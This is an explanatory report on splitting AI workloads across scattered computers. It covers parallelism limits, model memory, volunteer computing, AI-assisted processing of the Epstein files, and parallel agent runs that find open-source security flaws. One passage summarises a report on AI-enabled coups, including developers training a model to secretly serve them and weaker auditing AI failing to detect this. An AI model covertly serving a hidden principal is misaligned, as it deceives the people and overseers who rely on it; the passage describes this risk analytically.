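# Which AI workloads can be split across scattered computers

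## What makes an AI workload splittable

Most AI computing takes place in data centres, where one company links thousands of chips in a building with very fast cables. Gaming PCs, university labs, small offices and rented servers also hold a good deal of computing power. Dispersed compute means computers like these, which are in many places, have many owners and are connected only by the ordinary internet. Whether they can do a data centre's work depends on the job. Some AI workloads break into pieces that scattered machines can finish separately, while others are a single chain of steps that extra machines do not shorten.

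Suppose a newspaper has a million letters and wants a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, which reads and writes text) to sort each one by subject. If one computer needs 30 seconds per letter, it needs 347 days for the lot. Give a thousand computers a thousand letters each and they finish in a little over eight hours. Now suppose a mathematician wants one long proof, in which every step rests on the steps before it. Here a thousand computers are hardly better than one. The second computer can't start on step two until the first has finished step one, and by then the first may as well carry on alone. (A thousand computers could try a thousand different proofs, which raises the odds that one of them works. It doesn't finish any particular proof sooner.)

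The letters are independent tasks, meaning they don't depend on each other while they run. Computer scientists call such work embarrassingly parallel because it is so easy to divide. The proof is a serial chain, in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

The two jobs need different kinds of speed. Latency is the delay before a result or message arrives, and throughput is the total work finished per second across all tasks. The extra 999 computers multiplied the newspaper's throughput by a thousand but left the latency of each letter at 30 seconds. This delay is fine because nobody at the newspaper is waiting for a particular letter. The mathematician is waiting for one result, so only latency matters.

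### Amdahl's law

Real jobs usually have some parts that can be split and some that can't. When several people sort letters, someone has to collect the letters and hand them out first, and someone has to merge the results afterwards. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how much the parts that can't be split limit the speedup from adding more workers.

Let the whole job take one unit of time on one machine, and let *s* be the share of it that is serial. With *N* machines the serial share still takes *s*. The rest, 1 − *s*, shrinks to (1 − *s*)/*N*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

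speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 5% of the work is serial, 1,000 machines give a speedup of 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 20. About 20 machines would give the same speedup if all the work could be split evenly among them.

| Serial share of the job | 10 machines | 100 machines | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
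| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 0.1% of a workload must run serially, a thousand machines speed it up about 500 times, half the ideal. If 5% must run serially, the first hundred machines give a speedup of 16.8 and the next nine hundred add less than 3.

Amdahl's law can underestimate the gain from adding machines because it holds the size of the job fixed. People with more machines often take on more work, and if the newspaper gets ten million letters but the merging takes no longer than before, the serial share falls. The law can also overestimate the gain because it leaves out the time machines spend sending each other data. Over the internet that time can be large, and a job with enough back-and-forth can run slower on many machines than on one.

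### How a language model runs

A language model can be treated here as a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Running the model means using those numbers to do arithmetic on text. The text goes in and comes out as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

Each run has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, and the chip can process all of its tokens in parallel because they are available from the start. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. *AlignedServe* (2026), a paper on software for running models, explains that each new token depends on all the tokens before it, in both the prompt and the answer so far. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 1,000 steps in sequence. Some recent models can reduce the number of steps by guessing a few tokens ahead and checking the guesses together, but the remaining steps still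 have to run in order.

Sorting a letter is nearly all prefill, because the model reads several hundred tokens and writes only one or two. Writing a long proof is nearly all decode. *SweetSpot* (2026), a study of the energy that models use, reports that decode often takes up most of the running time for long outputs.

Decode also wastes hardware, at least when it handles one answer at a time. For every token, the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a small model with seven billion parameters on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The parameters take up 14 GB and the memory delivers 2,039 GB per second, so reading them takes about 7 milliseconds per token, which limits a single answer to about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic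 units could handle something like 10,000 tokens per second, so they mostly sit idle.

Decoding many separate answers together uses the chip more fully. After reading the parameters once, the chip uses them to compute the next token of 64 answers instead of one. Each answer is still generated one token at a time, but all 64 advance together in not much more time than one would take. For a model of this size on an A100, Lian and colleagues put effective use of the chip at 5–10% with a single answer and 80–90% with a batch of 64. However, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that throughput levels off as batches grow, while the delay for each token keeps rising.

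Commercial services hold back because of that delay. A person at a screen expects the first word within half a second to two seconds and a new token every 50–100 milliseconds after that, and the software gives up throughput to stay within those limits. Lian and colleagues measured this loss by running a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with 1,000 simulated sessions of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. No human reads an agent's intermediate steps, so nobody benefits from the limits on delay. The strictest setting reduced throughput by 15% when each session had about 8,000 tokens, and by 60%, from 5,130 tokens per second to 2,050, when each had 64,000.

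The test removed every pause between requests to bring out the worst case, and a setting closer to what commercial services use reduced throughput by 20%. On simulated human chat, with pauses, that setting reduced it by about 2%. The size of the effect varies a lot, but it favors dispersed compute, because a job with nobody waiting gets more work out of the same chip and is also hurt least by a slow internet connection.

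### Memory, replicas and sharding

Large data centres often give prefill to one group of machines and decode to another. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal AI computer, points out that a home computer usually has to do both. The computer also has to hold the model, which most home computers can't do.

The memory needed for a model's parameters is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. At 16 bits, a common precision for a full-size model, each parameter takes two bytes. Engineers can round the parameters more coarsely, which is called quantisation, and at 4 bits each takes half a byte. The model loses some quality, and how much depends on the model and the method.

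| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures are minimums. In August 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Its 4-bit version takes up about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. That is roughly 5 bits per parameter, because "4-bit" versions normally keep some parts at higher precision. The machine also needs room for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far and grows as the text gets longer.

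The difference between 13.5 GB and 17 GB matters because a 16 GB graphics card can hold the first but not the second. *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports the November 2026 results of the monthly hardware survey run by Steam, the PC games shop. Of the machines surveyed, 35% had 8 GB of graphics memory, 21% had 12 GB, 17% had 16 GB and only 2.3% had 24 GB. So the 4-bit model fits entirely on the cards of a few gamers in a hundred, and gamers own better cards than most people. The monthly figures also fluctuate. In August, *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* (Lilly, 2026) warned that an apparent shift to 16 GB cards might be a quirk of the data.

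A model of this size is quite usable on the right hardware. The RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory and reads it at 1.8 TB per second. The calculation that gave 145 tokens per second for the A100 gives at most about 105 for this card when it generates a single answer one token at a time. Tom's Hardware also ran into severe software bottlenecks, so fitting the model into memory is necessary but not always enough.

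Compressing a model further could let many more machines run it. The company PrismML offers two versions of an earlier Qwen model, also with 27 billion parameters, at 5.9 GB and 3.9 GB. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), the smaller one runs on an iPhone. The sizes match what the memory rule gives for a little under two bits and a little over one bit per parameter. The rule doesn't predict how much worse the model gets, so anyone planning to use such a version on a real archive would want to test it on a sample first.

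The strongest open-weight models are too large for a single consumer GPU. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts it at about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits and notes that being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi's weights alone would fill 44 RTX 5090s. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 104 billion parameters at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because the next token may need different parameters.

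Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes a partial exception, software that runs a 1.5 TB model on a machine with 25 GB of main memory. It is slow because nearly all of the model has to stay in slower storage while it runs. Whether it is too slow depends on who is waiting for the output. A machine producing a hypothetical one token per second would be far too slow for conversation, but it would write about 65,000 words a day.

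Owners of small machines can also pool them to run a big model. A replica is a complete copy of a model that one machine or site can run alone. Sharding divides one copy among several machines, which must then exchange data for every token. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decentralised computing and AI, lists the main ways to shard a model. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. In tensor parallelism, the machines share the arithmetic inside each layer and combine their results before moving on. Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different machines.

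Sharding a model across chips is routine inside a data centre. Allen and colleagues note that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can serve DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and links between neighbouring chips there can carry terabits per second. Connections between scattered homes are far slower, so every token would have to wait for the network. Replicas of a model avoid this problem because they don't need to communicate with each other, so ten of them can sort letters ten times as fast as one, wherever they are.

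Institutions could also host replicas. A university or a newspaper consortium with a few racks of chips could hold a full copy of Kimi, and a hundred such sites would still count as dispersed compute. There would be far fewer of these hosts than there are owners of gaming PCs.

### Volunteer computing

Scientists have been sending independent tasks to other people's computers for thirty years. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which looks for very large prime numbers, began in January 1996. SETI@home, which looked for alien signals in radio telescope data, and Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, later drew several hundred thousand volunteers each. Since 2004 many projects have used BOINC, free software that the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2002.

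Volunteer computing projects all work in much the same way. A project's server keeps a queue of small jobs. A program on the volunteer's computer contacts the server, downloads a job, works on it with whatever capacity the owner isn't using, uploads the result and fetches another. The volunteer's computer always makes the first contact, because home firewalls tend to block connections from outside. If the computer stops responding halfway through a job, the server can give the job to another one, but this only works because no other job is waiting for the result.

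Results from strangers' computers need checking. Some computers miscalculate, and in SETI@home's early days some participants submitted faked work to collect credits. The usual check is to send each job to at least two computers and accept the result only if they agree closely enough, which at least doubles the computing needed. Agreement is harder to judge with language models. Even without errors or cheating, two computers can return differently worded answers to the same prompt, because models usually pick each token partly at random and different chips round their arithmetic differently. This makes summaries of a letter harder to check than labels chosen from a fixed list.

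The size of a volunteer pool also matters, and in practice it has depended on how many people cared about the project at the time. The number of computers in the world is a far higher limit. In August 2026, BOINC had about 25,000 active participants with 131,000 computers, which together averaged 15.2 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second). About fifty A100s match that on paper, but the comparison overstates the A100s' relative power because their peak figure is for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. In April 2020, after the COVID-19 pandemic had brought a rush of volunteers, Folding@home reached 2,430 petaflops, 160 times BOINC's August 2026 figure.

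### Why it matters who can run AI

A use of AI is countervailing when people outside a powerful institution use it to check, resist or keep up with that institution. Examples include a reporter going through a ministry's files with a language model, an auditor testing a company's AI system, and a volunteer looking for security holes in software that hospitals rely on.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, offers one argument for caring about such uses. It examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a country, and one danger it identifies is exclusive access. Advanced AI would be good at tasks that help in taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. If everyone had those capabilities, a takeover would still be hard, because "different actors could keep each other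 in check". But Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs leave fewer companies able to build the best models, a company that automates its own research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining efforts into one. Inside a company, once AI does the researchers' work, executives could keep the strongest models for themselves, and outsiders might not know what those models could do.

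Checking also depends on how strong each side's AI is. Forethought worries about developers who train a model to secretly serve them, and notes that auditors might miss this simply because their AI is weaker than the developer's.

The report's remedy is to share capabilities with many parties, but not every capability with everyone. It would make help with strategy widely available, give hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and keep military abilities away from the public, under the control of several government bodies. The caution about hacking applies fully to dispersed compute, because software that spreads a search for security flaws over a thousand homes works just as well for thieves.

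Forethought was writing about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the access it recommends would mostly be granted by companies and governments, which could also withdraw it. People can keep running an open-weight model on their own computers without anyone's permission, so it is a more dependable way to check the powerful, though a less capable one. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard built from real users' sessions with agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 TB, much more than the model that fits on a gaming card.

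How much someone can do with a good model also depends on how many copies they can run. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. A reporter with one graphics card can use the same sort of tool, but on a far smaller scale. Whether many such people can make up the difference together depends on the work. Ten thousand small owners can add up to substantial throughput on independent tasks, but when each step needs the result of the one before, they are no faster than whichever of them has the best machine.

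### Five questions

Allen and colleagues think decentralised networks may work well for jobs that don't need quick answers, such as document review and meeting summaries. They also say the field lacks systematic measurements of which jobs suit which networks. Until those measurements exist, five questions offer a rough way to sort jobs.

1. Do the tasks need each other's results? If they don't, machines can work separately and throughput grows with their number. If they do, a good deal depends on how often. Swapping results once an hour is a much lighter burden than swapping them at every token.

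2. Does the model fit on one machine? If so, every participant can run a replica. If not, the choices are a smaller model, a larger site, or sharding.

3. How soon does someone need the answer? A person in conversation notices a delay of a second or two. Allen and colleagues mention AI research assistants that may take up to 30 minutes to reply, and an archive can often wait for days.

4. May strangers see the data? A computer ordinarily has to hold the text in readable form while the model works on it, so its owner can read it too. That is no trouble with published court records and could be disastrous with a whistleblower's letters. Some chips have a sealed area, a trusted execution environment, that aims to hide the data from the machine's owner, but Allen and colleagues attach important provisos to such protection.

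5. Can anyone check a returned answer? Sometimes checking is cheap: a test input either crashes the program or it doesn't. Otherwise the organiser can repeat some of the work on a second machine, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the machine really ran the agreed model on the agreed text. Such a proof would catch a volunteer who skipped the work. It would not catch a model that misread the letter.

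## Reading a mass release of documents

On 30 January 2026, the US Department of Justice published over three million pages from investigations of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. A law signed the previous November required the release. The department said the total, including earlier batches, was nearly 3.5 million pages.

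The department's figure of 3.5 million is for pages, although some reports, including an article by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, give it as the number of documents. beSpacific's *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Databases and Data Explorers* lists a February 2026 scan of the department's website that found 1,380,941 documents. *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Database*, from the independent project epstein-data, counts 1.43 million documents with 2.9 million pages, or about two pages each. *Epstein Files Engine*, by Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues at the New York Times (2026), reports 2,683,926 PDF pages in the January release alone. Three million pages is therefore a reasonable round number for estimating the computing, leaving aside the videos and separate images.

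### What newsrooms used AI for

The Epstein files were hard to use as published. A 2026 Columbia Journalism Review article, *In the DOJ’s Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal*, describes pages out of sequence and without context, in folders with names like "Data Set 6". The BBC copied the documents into its own database and built a search system for them. The Guardian used Giant, its in-house document tool. The Miami Herald used Google's Pinpoint, which turns scans into searchable text, and Everlaw, a platform for legal document review. George Zornick, an editor at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that AI can misread context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, so he would use it only as a starting point for reporting.

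The New York Times built an AI agent, the Epstein Files Engine, which takes a reporter's question in plain English and writes database queries to answer it. The queries search the Epstein releases, the newspaper's own archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines, so the answer can separate new information from what has already been reported. Each answer cites the pages it draws on. A prototype was running two days after the release, and reporters could use the Engine themselves from 9 February. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions. Nguyen and colleagues count roughly 60 targeted reports from the Engine, at least 20 of which contributed to published articles.

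The newspaper told its reporters not to trust the Engine's statistics and to assume its reports could contain errors. They had to check every finding against the cited documents and add their own reporting. Most leads failed at this stage, and many of those concerned living people and unproven allegations.

People outside newsrooms also searched the files. The BBC reported that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a trade envoy. That story began with a listener who had searched the files for initials, shortened names and place references.

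One person can also build a search tool. The House Oversight Committee had earlier released 33,295 pages in a badly organised Google Drive folder, mostly as images. According to 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*, a Reddit user called nicko170 used a language model to transcribe and summarise the pages, then put the results in an online database that anyone can search by person, organisation, place or date. Some of the transcripts are gibberish, presumably because the originals were blurry or handwritten. The database gives the name of each original file so readers can look it up.

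A slightly larger group made Jmail, which displays Epstein's emails in a copy of Gmail's interface. CJR reports that it started with about $10,000 from one of its makers and now relies on donations and more than ten volunteers.

### Steps that need only one page

The first few steps in turning scans into a database like nicko170's treat each page separately. A model transcribes the page, lists the names and dates on it, tags it by type and subject, and writes a short summary. This work doesn't depend on any other page, so page 1 and page 2,000,000 can go to machines on different continents.

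Small models can do the transcription. *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) describes an open-weight model with one billion parameters. It takes up about 2 GB at 16 bits, so almost any recent graphics card can hold it. On a single H100 it transcribed 5.71 pages per second, a rate that would finish three million pages in about six days. A competing model with eight billion parameters transcribed 3.28 pages per second and would take about eleven days.

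Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. The smaller model scored 83.2 out of 100 overall on a standard test of document transcription but only 42.2 on the test's old scans, and Taghadouini and colleagues call its transcription of handwriting inconsistent. In about 0.5% of outputs, it seemed to get stuck repeating itself. At that rate, it would fail this way on about 15,000 of three million pages, and any names on those pages might never reach the later steps.

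A machine can also list the people, projects and incidents in a document without seeing any other document. *Follow the Entities* (2026) describes software that starts from these to build a map of a document collection before anyone has asked a question.

Sending the pages to the machines is manageable too. Micah Lee writes in *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself* that an earlier release of 26,000 documents was about 40 GB. If the Justice Department's documents are about the same size on average, the whole set is roughly 2 TB. Each of 100 machines would download about 21 GB, which takes half an hour on a 100-megabit connection.

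A page may make no sense when read separately from the others. Suppose one page ends with a question about a payment, and the next begins "Yes, he agreed to it on Thursday." A model given only the second page can't determine who agreed or to what, and its summary will be vague or wrong.

ZenML's *Semantic Data Processing at Scale with AI-Powered Query Optimization* describes how DocETL, a system for processing documents with language models, gives context to each piece of a split document. It can add the preceding text, a summary of everything earlier in the document, or general information such as a table of contents. Adding a neighbouring page only gives the model more text to read. With a running summary, the pages have to be processed in order, because the summary of pages 1 to 9 has to exist before the model reads page 10. That would matter for a thousand-page deposition, but the average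 Epstein document has two pages, and different documents can still go to different machines. It therefore makes sense to give each machine whole documents instead of single pages.

Someone first has to work out which pages belong together. With the House release, nicko170 had to rebuild documents from separate scans, and some attempts failed. Adding neighbouring pages also doesn't help when an email mentions a meeting that only a flight log in another folder can confirm.

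### Steps that need results from everywhere

If one machine lists "Jeffrey Epstein", another "J. Epstein" and a third just "Epstein", someone who clicks on one name will miss the pages under the other two until a later step merges the names. Topics have the same problem. In an example from Data People Group's *Reimagining LLM-Powered Unstructured Data Analysis with DocETL* (2024), a first pass over a set of texts produced 339 themes, with "social security and medicare" and "medicare and social security" as separate entries. A merging step cut the number of themes by 55%.

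After merging the names, the software can link documents that mention the same person and put dated events in order. *Follow the Entities* keeps only names that occur in more than one document, so a document whose only important name came out garbled has no links. People can still find it by searching the text, if they think of the right words.

Merging requires the results from every machine but not the scans. A 200-token summary takes up about a kilobyte, so summaries of three million pages come to about 3 GB, which fits on a laptop. One ordinary computer can therefore merge the results while other machines do the computationally heavy reading.

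Some of the merging can also be split across other machines. The epstein-data project has about 18,000 people in its network, which makes 162 million possible pairs of names. A simple program can rule out most pairs because the names look nothing alike, and separate machines can then use a language model to check the doubtful ones. The results have to be collected in one place, because one machine may match A with B while another matches B with C, and someone has to decide whether all three are the same person. A wrong match could attribute one man's emails to another man with the same name.

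Finding duplicate pages also combines separate and central work. The Times needed to do this because the January release repeated material from earlier ones, sometimes with new page numbers or as a slightly crooked scan. The method that Nguyen and colleagues devised, called Diff, turns each page into a list of 449 numbers. Of these, 384 represent the meaning of the text, 64 represent the pattern of light and dark on the page, and one is a constant that prevents errors on blank pages. For two pages that both have text and a visible pattern, the similarity score is:

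score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

Diff treats two pages as duplicates if the score is at least 0.92, so the two similarities must add up to at least 1.76 out of a possible 2.

Any machine can compute the 449 numbers for a page without access to the other pages. Comparing the pages requires the numbers for all of them, and 2.68 million pages make 3.6 trillion pairs. At four bytes per number, the lists take up only 4.8 GB, and one modern graphics card could in principle compare every pair within minutes. The Times instead used a search service in Google's cloud.

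Nguyen and colleagues later tested Diff on 400 hand-labelled pairs. They estimate that it caught 86% of true duplicates but that only 28% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. Diff flagged about 630,000 pages, so several hundred thousand of the flags were probably wrong. These errors could hide evidence, because a sample query in their paper excludes flagged pages from the search results.

Many of the false matches were useful in another way. Some were copies of the same page with different redactions, where one copy can reveal a name that the other hides. A machine that has only one of the copies can't compare them to find the name.

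### How many machines the job takes

If each page has 700 tokens of transcribed text and the model writes 200 tokens of names, dates, tags and summary per page, three million pages mean 2.1 billion tokens to read and 600 million to write. A graphics card that reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 1,000 would take 420,000 seconds to read and 600,000 seconds to write, or about 12 days in total. A hundred such cards would need just under three hours. Adding the page before and the page after to every prompt would triple the reading and bring one card's total to about 22 days.

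Those speeds are assumptions, but measured ones are similar. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) tested a model with eight billion parameters on gaming cards, with 64 requests at a time. Prompts averaged about 2,000 tokens and answers were limited to 512, which is close to the proportions here. An RTX 5090 generated 1,683 tokens per second while also processing the prompts, and the much cheaper RTX 5060 Ti generated 411. For models of similar size, *Bench360* (2025) reports up to 648 tokens per second on an A10 and 964 on an A30, two modest data-centre cards.

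Many potential volunteers have no suitable graphics card. Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026), in *Capacity over TFLOPS*, measured how fast a language model runs on an ordinary processor. They loaded a 4-bit model with 27 billion parameters into the main memory of a desktop whose 6 GB graphics card was far too small to hold it. The desktop took 18.4 seconds to produce its first token and then wrote 2.36 tokens per second. An older mobile workstation wrote only 0.62 tokens per second. At the desktop's speed, one machine would take about eight years to write the output for three million pages. Writing it in a day would take about 2,900 machines.

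| Hardware and model size | One machine | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed graphics card | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| RTX 5090, 8 billion parameters | 4.1 days | 1 hour |
| RTX 5070 Ti, 8 billion parameters | 6.7 days | 1.6 hours |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 8 billion parameters | 17 days | 4.1 hours |
| Desktop processor, 2 billion parameters | 1 year | 3.6 days |
| Desktop processor, 27 billion parameters | 8 years | 29 days |

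The processor rows count only the writing, and no row includes transcription. The larger model should also give better answers than the smaller ones, so the rows don't all represent the same quality of result.

A few graphics cards are enough to read the Epstein files once with a small model. One RTX 5090 would finish in less than a week, before the Times opened its Engine to reporters. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 GB when stored at 4 bits per parameter. It would therefore fit on a card with 8 GB of memory, the most common size in the Steam survey, though with less room for processing many pages together.

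Pooling becomes necessary if the participants have only ordinary processors. BOINC's volunteers have far more than 2,900 computers, so a popular project could plausibly find that many, but using them this way would waste a lot of electricity. Yune and colleagues estimate that their desktop produced 0.020 tokens per joule with the large model. At that rate, the whole job would use about 8,300 kilowatt-hours. The desktop would use almost 800 even with a two-billion-parameter model. The RTX 5090 would use about 32 kilowatt-hours with its eight-billion-parameter model, based on Knoop and Holtmann's measurements.

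Pooling also makes sense when the archive is much larger or the deadline is hours away. The biographer Robert Caro estimates that Lyndon Johnson's presidential library holds more than 45 million pieces of paper. Counting each as one page, an RTX 5090 would need about two months to process them, and a hundred would need 15 hours. Renting is an alternative to pooling. *DharmaOCR* (2026) gives commercial transcription prices of $1.50 to $30 per thousand pages, or $4,500 to $90,000 for three million.

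Adding machines helps less once merging and checking take up most of the time. If those take one day, the whole job takes about five days on a single RTX 5090 and just over one day on a hundred. The human work takes much longer than a day. CJR observed that the release favored the outlets with the most resources, while the Miami Herald, whose reporter Julie K. Brown had revived the case in 2018, relied on wire copy for many of its online stories. A borrowed graphics card would help a local paper find pages, but the paper would still need reporters to phone people and check flight logs.

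### Whose machines may see the text

A newsroom can send public documents to strangers' computers because the strangers could download them anyway. Sending an unpublished leak is riskier because the documents might identify the source or warn the people under investigation, and the newsroom can't recall the copies. Using a company's service carries a similar risk. Lee recommends Google's Pinpoint for fully public documents but advises against it for private ones, because using it means sharing a copy with Google.

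Encryption in transit stops someone tapping the connection from reading the text, but the volunteer's computer has to decrypt the text before the model can use it, so the volunteer could still read it.

The trusted execution environments mentioned earlier partly solve this. The chip signs a statement of which software is running in its sealed area. The newsroom's server checks the signature and sends the decryption key only if the software is the agreed version. This protects against a curious owner with ordinary tools. But the newsroom has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken such protections when they had physical access to the machine, as a volunteer does at home. Most gaming cards also lack the feature, so requiring it would exclude much of the hardware that makes dispersed compute attractive.

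For a leak the size of the Epstein files, a newsroom can avoid the problem by using its own machines. Knoop and Holtmann price an RTX 5090 at $2,000. Even the slow desktop could run a fairly large model and write 200 tokens about each of 10,000 leaked pages in about ten days, without the text leaving the office. Several newsrooms that trust each other could also divide a leak among their own computers, which would still be dispersed compute, but with few owners.

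Public releases can contain material that should have stayed private. Thousands of the Epstein documents included survivors' names, and some contained their addresses, bank details or unredacted nude photographs, some probably of minors. The Justice Department later took thousands of documents down. A project that had already sent those pages to volunteers couldn't be sure of deleting every copy, and some volunteers might have illegal images without knowing it. Screening the images centrally and sending out only text would reduce the risk, but the text can still contain names that should have been removed.

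### Contracts, court records and company filings

Much of what governments and companies publish can go through the same steps. Company filings are full of tables, which specialised models can read quickly. *POTATR* (2026) describes a model that processes over 52,000 pages per hour on a single A10G, a data-centre card, so three million pages would take about two and a half days. The fastest general vision-language model that the researchers ran on their own hardware processed 1,847 pages per hour. General models write out a table one token at a time, so bigger tables take longer, whereas POTATR's running time per page does not depend on the number of cells.

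A language model is sometimes the wrong tool for extracting data from documents. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing* describes how the California newsroom CalMatters tried generative AI on disclosure forms but couldn't get reliable data out of them. CalMatters went back to PDF Plumber, an open-source program that extracts text and tables from PDFs.

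Images can also be independent tasks. When Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, was flooding the social network X with sexualised fake pictures, the Times collected 525,000 images and ran two vision models on them. According to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, at least 41% of the posts likely contained sexualised images of women. The models could check each image separately, and the results had to be combined only for the final count.

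Court records usually arrive a few at a time, so sorting them hardly requires more than one computer. For example, a tool described in CJR uses a small custom model to sort search warrants and messages a reporter every hour with the ones that may be worth reading.

The linking step often matters most for contracts and permits. A Norwegian team spent two years comparing fishing catches with quotas and found no clear discrepancies, so it turned the data into a search tool that shows which companies own which vessels. GIJN suggests doing the same for mining permits, drug licences and public procurement. Two firms that bid against each other may have the same owner without either bid mentioning it. Scattered machines can extract the company names from a million contracts, but finding the shared owner requires combining those names with the ownership records.

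## Searching open-source code for security flaws with many agent runs

Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and many companies build products on it. Volunteers or non-profit foundations often maintain the code. A security flaw in a popular open-source program can therefore expose thousands of organisations that have never dealt with the people who would have to fix it.

Public code also lets anyone look for the flaws, and language models have become good at this. On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

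### Dividing the search

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually strong at computer security, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes searching a program with many agent runs, each of which is one attempt by the model. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Each run then focuses on a different file, so that hundreds of runs don't all find the same flaw.

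No run needs another run's result, so a thousand runs could go to a thousand machines. The steps within each run happen in order. The model reads the code, suspects a flaw, runs the program to test for it, and uses the result to decide what to try next. The run ends when the model either reports a flaw or says it found nothing. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system, cost under $20,000 in total and produced dozens of findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

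Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare got better results from about fifty agents running at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one part of the code, than from a single agent. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), they estimate that a single agent working on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what needs checking before it reaches the limit on how much text it can handle.

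Some steps had to happen in order. One agent mapped the program and wrote the list of tasks before the others started. Afterwards, separate agents tried to disprove each finding, merged the duplicates and sent thinly covered areas back for another round. These hand-offs happen a few times per search rather than at every token, and each involves only some pages of text, so an ordinary internet connection is fast enough.

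Model size is a bigger obstacle for scattered machines, because the best models don't fit in a gaming card's memory. Giving the easier work to smaller models partly solves this. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes a system in which a light model filters the code, a medium one lists what it contains and a heavy one does the difficult reasoning. The foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, can use open-weight models on its own hardware for the first two steps. Volunteers with gaming cards could plausibly do much of the filtering, while larger sites do the reasoning.

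### What repeated runs add

A run can easily miss a flaw that another run of the same model would find, because models pick their tokens partly at random and may follow a different suspicion each time. Let *p* be the chance that one run finds a particular flaw. The chance that it misses is 1 − *p*, and if the runs are statistically independent, the chance that all *k* of them miss is (1 − *p*)^*k*. So the chance that at least one finds the flaw is:

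chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 2%, a single run will almost certainly fail. With 100 runs, the chance that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Reaching a 50% chance of at least one success takes 35 runs, and reaching 99% takes 228.

Those runs all have to search the file that contains the flaw. If an organiser spreads 1,000 runs evenly over 100 files, each file gets ten, and the chance of finding a flaw that a single run has a 2% chance of finding falls to 18%. If the organiser rates the files first and correctly rules out 80 of them, the other 20 get 50 runs each and the chance rises to 64%.

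Runs can be divided among computers as long as none has to wait for another. For the formula to hold, they must also be statistically independent, meaning that one run's failure doesn't make another's more likely, but copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws.

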